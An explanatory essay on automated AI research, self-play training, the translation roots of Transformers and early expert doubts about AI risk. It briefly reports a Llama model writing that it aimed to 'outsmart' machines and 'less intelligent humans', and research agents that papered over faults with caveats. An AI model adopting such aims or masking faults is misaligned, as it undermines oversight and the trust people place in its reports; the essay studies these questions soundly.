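The method raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights from about 57 to 62 on programming tests and from 24 to 39 on mathematics, though none of the exercises were mathematics problems. Larger models gained more. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so the claim to have used "zero data" applies only to this last stage of training.

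In one training run, a Llama model reasoning about what exercise to set wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers flagged the passage as a reason for oversight. It may well be an echo of science fiction. The reward neither favoured nor discouraged it, because the computer checked only the code.

Progress is less certain without a reliable way to check answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model write mathematics questions and another answer them, and treated the most common answer as correct. A small model's average mathematics score rose by about six and a half points. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Majority voting rewards a mistake when the model makes it in most of its attempts.

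Researchers have also disagreed about whether such training creates new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the same models without it solved as many problems or more when given a few hundred tries. This resembles the earlier finding that training translation systems mostly strengthened what was already probable. A team at Nvidia countered the same year that much longer training produced solutions the starting model never found. Both results could be true because the amounts of training differed.

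### How much AI research AI does

Self-play changes a network's weights using a training procedure that people wrote, while AI research changes the procedure itself. A language model that writes and tests training code for its successor is therefore closer to the self-improvement that worries safety researchers than AlphaGo Zero was, even if it never plays against itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

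The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted tasks that agents finished without intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

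Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but at only 25 per cent of complex coding jobs for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers divided their requests equally between the two, overall success would be 52 per cent. If they then made four fifths of their requests the easier kind, it would rise to 68 per cent without any change in the agents. OpenAI acknowledged that its mix of tasks had shifted, and the published averages do not separate the effect of that shift from improvement in the agents.

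Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for this in September. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5, which the research group Epoch AI devised to rate how far AI automates each of more than sixty research tasks. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and no measured work had reached level 5, full autonomy. One instance of Claude investigated how staff did each task and another assigned the level, so if Claude misjudges its own role, the error could affect the whole index.

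### Whether the research has sped up

Agents can write a lot of code without speeding up AI progress. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated. It looked at benchmark results for released and unreleased models, at computing power and at staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

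According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concludes that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

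Outsiders cannot check the most important step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There was also no control group, and progress can accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration across the industry that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This new technique would have sped up progress even if people had written all the code. METR itself thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

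If the estimate is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues this in steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still supplies one, better methods must supply three. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, then

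rate of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

Tripling that rate with the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Much of the argument depends on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a tripling would need less than five times the labour. The staff estimate is also weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

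Cotra worries more that the gains will compound, because faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted that analysis too. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

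METR's evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely but leaves its size very uncertain, and an extrapolation built on it is more uncertain still.

### Research questions without a scoreboard

Success on benchmarks for well-defined tasks is fairly clear, much as a game of Go has a clear winner. Much of research lacks such a clear measure of success, and a 2026 experiment tested AI agents on that kind of work.

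In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

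Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The essay's writers say that they are known for doubting explosive progress and that they recruited colleagues who disagreed. A reader suggested that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, might come from the software around the model, and that improving that software could fix them without a better model.

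The essay uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why such failures could matter so much. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest continues at its old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work of research goes a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, and if 90 per cent of the work does, about nine times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling could therefore be right even if agents are useless at open-ended questions. Cotra's compounding requires agents with some ability at those questions, unless progress can continue on checkable tasks alone. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it can. They expect rapid gains in areas such as efficiency, where a program can measure success, but say that researchers still have to measure how quickly agents can overcome their weakness at open-ended work.

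A Go program could play another game in seconds when it was unsure, but a researcher may need weeks of computing time to learn whether a new idea for training a large model works at full scale. Judgement about which ideas to try is therefore valuable, and agents get few chances to learn it by trial and error. Even so, agents may soon take over that part of the work. Staff OpenAI interviewed in the autumn still complained about the agents' research judgement, and when asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about the first stage of training.

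Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of change. Under the latest version, the threshold is met if AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the best previous sustained rate. The company said in early November that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

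## How did translation research lead to general-purpose AI?

The agents that now do part of AI companies' research run on large language models, which use a network design originally built for machine translation. Researchers developed that design in three steps between 2014 and 2017, mainly to improve translation into French and German.

### A sentence as one list of numbers

By 2014 neural networks were good at tasks such as recognising images, where every input and output has a fixed size. Sentences vary in length, and a translation often has more or fewer words than its source. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) handled this with two long short-term memory networks. An encoder compressed the whole source sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that list.

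Five such pairs of networks working together scored 34.81 BLEU from English to French, against 33.30 for a phrase-based system. No purely neural translator had beaten a phrase-based one on such a large test before, although the best system of the time scored 37.0. Much of the result came from feeding in the source sentence backwards, which raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6. This probably helped because it put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation.

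Two remarks in the paper now look more important than the score. Sutskever and colleagues described the decoder as essentially a language model (a program that predicts the next word) whose predictions also depended on a source sentence. Almost nothing in the design was specific to translation, and they expected the method to work for many other tasks that turn one sequence into another, such as question answering.

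### Attention

The weak point was the single list of numbers, which had to hold the whole sentence however long it was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced it with attention, the weighted average of source vectors that Google's translator adopted two years later. (Yoshua Bengio later led the International AI Safety Report.)

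To test the idea, the researchers trained networks with and without attention on the same data. The network with attention scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 for the one without. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the beginning well, but its ending said that the right depended on someone's state of health.

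Attention also let people see which source words the network was using. When translating "the man" as "l'homme", the network drew on both English words to choose "l'", because the French article depends on the noun after it.

### Self-attention

In Google's 2016 translator, attention linked two networks that processed text in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which kept the attention but removed the step-by-step processing. The Transformer also uses self-attention, which applies attention within a sentence so that each word's vector takes in information from the words around it.

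The network multiplies each word's vector by learned weights to get three new vectors. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information this word needs, the key describes what information a word can offer, and the value is the information itself. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

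The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Each key has dₖ numbers, and dividing the scores by the square root of dₖ stops them from growing too large when the vectors are long. Softmax turns the scores into weights, as in the 2016 translator, and the program uses the weights to average the values.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the phrase "the river bank". Each key has four numbers, so √dₖ is 2, and the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1). In each value, the first number stands for water and the second for money.

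| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The result for "bank" is

0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.79, 0.12)

Before self-attention, the vector for "bank" was split evenly between water and money. After one round, it is mostly about water. Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers don't have neat labels like these.

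The standard Transformer runs eight of these calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned weights. When Vaswani and colleagues plotted the results, some of the eight seemed to specialise in particular tasks, such as linking "its" to the noun it referred to. Self-attention alone can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so the program also adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position.

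### Why training could grow

A recurrent network, the older type, cannot process the fiftieth word of a sentence until it has finished the forty-ninth. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and processing words one at a time leaves much of that capacity unused. A Transformer layer can compute the vectors for all fifty words together.

During training, the Transformer can process the output in parallel too. It already has the complete human translation, so it can predict every word at once, as long as it hides the later words from each position. It hides them by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In use, the Transformer still produces one token at a time.

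Self-attention also shortens the path information takes between words. A recurrent network needs 49 steps to carry information from the first word to the fiftieth, while self-attention needs one. But self-attention has to score each word against every word in the text, including itself, which means 2,500 scores for fifty words and 25 million for a document of 5,000 words.

The larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, over two points above the previous best, and 41.8 from English to French. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, whereas Google's 2016 network took six days on 96 older ones. Comparing the number of arithmetic operations is fairer. Even the smaller Transformer used about one fifty-fifth as many as a group of Google's 2016 networks, and it scored higher from English to German, 27.3 to 26.30.

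Researchers could use that saving to train bigger networks on more text. Vaswani and colleagues had already found that bigger Transformers translated better. They also trained one to break English sentences into their grammatical parts. With little tuning, it scored 92.7, close to the best specialised system's 93.3.

### Translation as a by-product

A translator of this kind needs sentences that people have already translated. A language model needs only text, because it practises predicting each word from the words before it:

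P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is the formula of Google's translator without the source sentence X. That translator hallucinated by continuing its own text, but continuing text is all a language model is trained to do.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI trained in this way. It had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team reasoned that text contains demonstrations of many tasks, and that a model must learn the tasks to predict the text well. For example, one page in the training data quotes a Canadian candidate in French and continues "which translates as". A model has to translate the quotation to predict what follows, although nobody has labelled the passage as a translation exercise.

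The team had deliberately removed pages in other languages, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, or 0.025 per cent of the text. To ask for a translation, they gave the model several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. It scored 5 BLEU into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 into English, which it modelled far better, but the best system trained without sentence pairs had reached 33.5.

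In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called GPT-2's translation "rudimentary" and expected such abilities to improve with more data and computing power. It listed better translation among the likely benefits, but at first withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. A translation system raises that worry much less, since somebody has to write the text first.

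OpenAI's expectation proved right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on text that was still 93 per cent English. GPT-3 scored 21.2 translating French into English with only an instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. The examples were part of the input and changed none of the weights. Since a single example helped so much, GPT-3 must already have learned a good deal of French in training, and the example perhaps served mainly to show what kind of answer to give.

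GPT-3 remained weaker at translating out of English. It scored 21.0 into Romanian, while the best system trained without sentence pairs scored 35.2. The GPT-3 team suspected that the weakness came from how the model split words into fragments, a method OpenAI had designed for GPT-2's almost entirely English text.

The change of method is easiest to see in English-to-French translation, because researchers used the same 2014 news test throughout. They did not all compute BLEU the same way, so small differences in scores mean little.

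| System | Year | Training text | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, five networks | 2014 | Sentence pairs | 34.81 |
| Attention, one smaller network | 2014 | Sentence pairs | 28.45 |
| Google's translator, eight networks | 2016 | Sentence pairs | 41.16 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Sentence pairs | 41.8 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Web pages, nearly all English | 5 |
| GPT-3, with 64 examples | 2020 | General text, 93% English | 32.6 |

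The first GPT models translated much worse than earlier systems, but they let the user name the task in ordinary language. Google's multilingual network let the user choose only the target language, while GPT-3 could translate a sentence and then answer a trivia question with the same weights.

### General models in the translation contest

*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) tested three later GPT models and found them surprisingly competitive at translating between French and German, even though most of their training text was English. The official reports of the yearly WMT contest, listed in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), show the same shift. Their subtitles include "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" for 2023 and "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" for 2024.

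A year later, the general-purpose models were ahead. Konstantin Dranch co-wrote the official report, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). His separate summary, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025), counts the wins in the human evaluation. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, which still used conventional neural translators, scored below large language models on every task. Lingohub, a company that sells translation software, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs.

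For some languages, there was little left to improve on that test. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, that human judges gave in 2025 to the best-rated translation of each paragraph. The average was 98.9 from English to Simplified Chinese, but 88.9 to Estonian and 83.4 to Icelandic. These averages overstate how well any one system did, because no single system produced all the best-rated translations.

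The organisers made the 2026 WMT translation contest much harder, and it now tests a fair range of general skills. Entrants had to translate whole documents, including video transcripts and social media threads with screenshots, while following an instruction and leaving the formatting code intact. The organisers also added Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh (WMT, 2026).

Kanojia and colleagues' contest entry allows a rough comparison between large general models and smaller ones. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five smaller models, some of them built for translation, each translated the documents. A program then used automatic scores to pick one version of each document, and human judges rated the chosen versions. The entry was level with the strongest systems in the contest where the program had picked a translation from a large general model, and up to 17 points behind where it had not. More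 than half of the versions it picked came from the smaller models, so selecting by automatic score had evidently missed better translations.

Another 2026 ranking, from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), puts general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. The ranking used a language model as the judge. It placed people who corrected a machine's draft higher on average (1.3) than people who translated from scratch (13.3). Correcting a draft may give better results, or the model may rank translations higher when their wording stays close to the source, as it tends to in machine drafts. The FACET team left the question to human judges.

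Some entrants now focus on making good use of models that are already trained. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's system, in which a language model wrote a series of translations, each an attempt to refine the last. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, and the team submitted the winner. They used this method for all 23 translation directions in the contest.

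The design of general models came from translation research. Developers still make dedicated translators, but they now often start from a general model. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translator for 46 languages, which its developers made by further training Google's open Gemma 3 models. It beat several other open translators and was competitive with Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro.

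Translation is not solved, however. *North Small Translate* describes a popular older test as mostly "solved" by the best systems, but adds that the 2026 contest is significantly harder. The best models also still translate very poorly into languages such as Dinka.

### Gemini inside Google Translate

*New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) reported in August 2025 that people were translating around a trillion words a month with Google's products. It also introduced live conversation features that used Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. On 12 December, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced that Google was using Gemini to translate ordinary text too. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google wanted to translate idioms, slang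 and local expressions better. In 2026, Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* introduced a newer model that translates speech as it arrives.

Idioms are one reason a company that only wants a translator might choose a general model. An idiom may be rare in translated sentence pairs but common in novels, forums and film scripts, so a model trained on all of these has many more chances to learn its meaning.

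Users later found that the new mode sometimes responded to a text instead of translating it. The 2016 network had never learned to answer questions, although it could mistranslate them.

The interface may barely change when a company makes this switch, since the user still types a text and picks a language. A product can therefore look narrow while the model inside it is general. Tests of its translations reveal very little about what else the model can do, so finding that out requires testing the model itself. A regulator who sorted software by its advertised purpose would put the 2016 and 2025 versions of Google Translate in the same class.

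Google Translate mostly supports Drexler's view that translation stays a bounded task however much the translator knows. It takes in text or speech and returns a translation, and a general model used this way has only the access to the world that the product gives it. But one mode sometimes answers the text instead of translating it. This is a small exception to Drexler's account, and it would matter more in a product that could also send messages or change files. We can also no longer safely assume that a company will build a narrow system for a narrow task.

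### Were the translators of 2016 dangerous, then?

People who saw Google's translator as a step towards more general AI were right about the direction of research. Some of the methods and researchers behind machine translation moved on to general-purpose AI. Quoc Le co-wrote the 2014 sequence-to-sequence paper and Google's announcement of its translator, and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2014 paper and the GPT-2 paper.

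The fact that later AI systems used attention doesn't mean that Google's 2016 translation network was itself dangerous. Attention is a way of averaging vectors, and it works just as well in a program that parses grammar. The abilities that now concern safety researchers depended on later decisions to train on general text instead of sentence pairs, to make the networks hundreds of times larger, and eventually to give them tools and long tasks. The 2016 network had attention but none of these later changes.

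The path is also much easier to see in hindsight. In 2017 the Transformer was one of several new designs competing on the same tests. Its English-to-French score of 41.8 was barely above the 41.29 of a group of convolutional networks, a rival design, but it used about a fiftieth of the computation. Someone who followed only translation quality could easily have missed this drop in computation, which was the most important change.

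Researchers might have developed general-purpose models without working on translation. Language models are older than neural translators, and Sutskever and colleagues credit Alex Graves with an earlier form of attention, from his work on generating sequences. Translation was a convenient testing ground because it offered millions of examples, an agreed way to score results, and sentences in which distant words depend on each other.

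The history better supports the case for starting safety research early. If safeguards take years to develop, as Russell argued, researchers need to start before the systems that require them exist. On that view, the direction of translation research was a reason to start, even though the translator itself posed no risk of loss of control. Researchers would have had little warning. In February 2019 Radford and colleagues described current AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", and the paper on GPT-3 appeared fifteen months later.

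## Why did some experts call the worry too early, and how have their reasons held up?

In the years around Google's switch to neural translation, several well-known researchers said that dangerous AI was too remote to worry about, and some cited translation as evidence of AI's limits. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning team, argued that translation systems learned too inefficiently to be on the way to human-level AI. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who also translates literature, argued that these systems understood nothing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with Ng that the danger was too far off to deserve much attention. They were largely right about the systems of the time, but their expectations have held up much less well.

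### Ng's argument from translation data

By 2015 Ng was at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that year, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that English-to-Chinese translation systems had already processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more language than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in a very different way.

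People still need far less data than machines do. By a common estimate, a twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times as many. But a machine may not need to learn as people do to perform as well as they do, because an inefficient method can reach the same level with enough data. Ng's argument was persuasive because the data seemed to have run out.

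It had run out only for sentences that came with a translation. Ng partly saw this himself. In a Quora answer from his time at Baidu, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples. He was excited about unsupervised learning because unlabelled data is much more plentiful. He added that everyone hoped for a breakthrough there, but nobody could predict when it would come.

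Within about five years of Ng's interview, GPT-3 had learned to translate French from unlabelled general text, using a network design that did not exist when he gave it. Ng was right that AI needed new ideas. But he had also suggested that AI might turn evil only in hundreds or thousands of years, and needing a new idea is very weak evidence of how long that idea will take to arrive.

People still make similar arguments. Shwartz (2025), in *AI language technologies are powerful but not without limits*, notes that recent progress came mainly from data, and that OpenAI itself says data is running out. Shwartz, who has written a book on automatic translation, expects no dramatic breakthroughs soon and thinks researchers will have to go "back to the drawing board".

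*Future of AI*, a March 2025 article from the University of Edinburgh, uses translation to predict how language models will develop. At the time, Google Translate covered 249 languages, fewer than 4 per cent of the world's total, and worked really well between only a handful. The article predicts that language models will likewise be excellent at a few tasks, mediocre at others and unreliable at the rest. It adds that translation researchers had already tried the obvious remedies, machine-generated training data and human feedback, with limited success.

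"A few" now looks much too low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026) that AI outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge. The comparison with translation probably fails because a program can check a proof or run a piece of code but can't reliably tell a good translation from a bad one. Machine-made training data for translation therefore tends to keep its errors, whereas a model can learn from proof or coding exercises it generates, as in *Absolute Zero*.

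The article's prediction that abilities would be uneven has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

### Hofstadter's two cars

Hofstadter tested Google Translate for a January 2018 essay in The Atlantic, reprinted by ArtsJournal as *The Shallowness of Google Translate*. His first test described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The program translated that phrase into French as "sa voiture et sa voiture".

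In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees in gender with the thing owned. The word for car is feminine, so "sa voiture" can mean either "his car" or "her car". It correctly translates each phrase separately, and it must have appeared many times in the network's training data. But using it for both phrases in the same sentence loses the contrast between husband and wife, which was the point of the sentence.

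Hofstadter then wrote his own French version, with "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui". The added words mean "hers" and "his", so the French now made clear who owned which car. The program translated this back into English as "his own car and his own car". This failure is worse than the first because the source contained the missing information. A reader of the blog Language Log suggested, as a partial explanation, that French speakers also add "à lui" for emphasis, which English expresses with "own". The program seems to have translated the emphasis but dropped the information that one owner was a woman.

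Translations from German and Chinese gave similar results. A German sentence saying that female scholars were out of the question became "scientists did not question anyway". In a Chinese memoir, the program treated part of a man's name, Zhongshu, as the word "book", and produced "the book of fear in the book".

Hofstadter concluded that the program processed strings of letters without any understanding that words stand for things. He accepted that a machine could in principle have ideas and experiences, but he predicted that machines would translate jokes, novels and poems well only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people.

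### Does a translator have to understand?

Hofstadter's critics mostly accepted his examples. Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) that nobody should expect a machine to match a skilled human translator, and that Google Translate was useful for getting the gist of a text. Mair also translated the Chinese passage himself before looking at Hofstadter's version. Hofstadter had worked on the passage for hours and had native speakers check it, and he had written "South Study special aide". Mair recognised the phrase as a term from the imperial court and wrote "the emperor's literary aide". Even a human translator with plenty of ideas and experiences can evidently lack the particular knowledge a text requires.

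A doctoral student in language processing objected in the comments that Hofstadter's explanations of the errors were guesswork. Hofstadter had said, for example, that the program translated a German word for political undesirables as "odd" because that was its usual translation in the database. The student replied that the network could in theory have used the context to choose a better word, and that nobody could tell why it hadn't without examining the network.

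The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit raised a more basic objection in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*. He argues that people should judge the translation and ignore the method, just as nobody says aeroplanes can't fly because they don't flap their wings. He also points out that he can translate passages about war without ever having fought in one. A reader asked whether he could do so if he had never read or heard about a war. This is a good question, but it supports Hofstadter less than it seems to, because a model trained on general text has been trained on a great deal of writing about war.

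Hofstadter's sentences would be a poor test of a current model. They have been online since 2018, along with his correct French version, so a model may have learned the answer. A fair test would need new sentences with the same translation difficulty.

Later research has weakened the claim that such networks only handle strings. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the features for "opposite" and "synonym" is hard to explain if nothing inside Claude corresponds to meaning. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as understanding. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who once studied under Hofstadter, argues that AI does not think or reason as people do and discusses better ways to measure what it can do.

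Hofstadter changed his mind. In an interview published in June 2023, he said he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, but had then watched them master chess and Go, improve at translation, and begin to write poetry. He thought systems like GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that they might overtake us within perhaps 5 years, or perhaps 20, a prospect he called "terrifying".

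Hofstadter was surprised, among other things, that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, from input to output. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had persuaded many readers that intelligence depends on systems that refer to themselves. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference into the models that now do so well, yet they can discuss themselves.

Hofstadter's change of mind matters because machines acquired specific abilities he had predicted they would lack for a very long time, though it is not itself evidence of danger. His original essay was about translation, not safety, and it is reassuring only if one assumes that a system without understanding can't do serious harm. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell rejected that assumption in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote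 that the risk comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and that it does not require consciousness or malice. A chess program can win without knowing what a king is, and their argument does not require a more dangerous optimiser to have that kind of understanding either.

### Is it safe to wait for a warning?

Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might be a real problem one day, but it was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. In his Quora answer, he added that the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses.

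Etzioni supported the same view with a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Of those who answered, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey hadn't asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They pointed out that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They preferred a survey by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising. It had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about consequences, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn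 out badly or catastrophically. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so that survey is weak evidence too.

They also recalled Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. But Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, erred the other way in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Because experts have been badly wrong in both directions, a plan that depends on knowing when such machines will arrive is a poor one.

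In 2019, Russell compared the risk from AI to a hypothetical asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say how long it would take to find a way to stop it. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was misleading because it suggests that nobody is trying to get there, while the AI industry was already spending huge sums on developing more advanced AI. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

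The underlying argument is easier to assess with symbols. Let W be the number of years between the first convincing warning sign and the danger itself, and let P be the number of years that preparation takes. People who wait for the sign before starting will be ready in time only if

W ≥ P

Suppose the sign comes 5 years before the danger and preparation takes 15. People who wait for the sign will be ready 10 years too late. To be ready on time, they would have to start 10 years before the sign, when the evidence is still unconvincing.

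This condition doesn't include the date of the danger. If Ng had known that the danger was 300 years away, he could safely have ignored it for 285. But he didn't know, and anyone who doesn't know the date has to rely on a warning. It is therefore more useful to know how W compares with P, which we can't learn from a survey about dates.

Ng had a better argument than the one about distance, which was that he couldn't see how to do useful work so early. Even if preparation has to start early, early work may achieve very little. Suppose people work for B years before the sign, and each of those years achieves a fraction e of what a normal year of preparation would. After the sign there might be an emergency programme, in which each year achieves c times as much as a normal year. They are then ready in time if

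e × B + c × W ≥ P

With 5 years of warning and 15 of preparation, and invented values for the rest, the number of early years needed varies enormously.

| Value of an early year (e) | Value of an emergency year (c) | Early years needed (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 30 |
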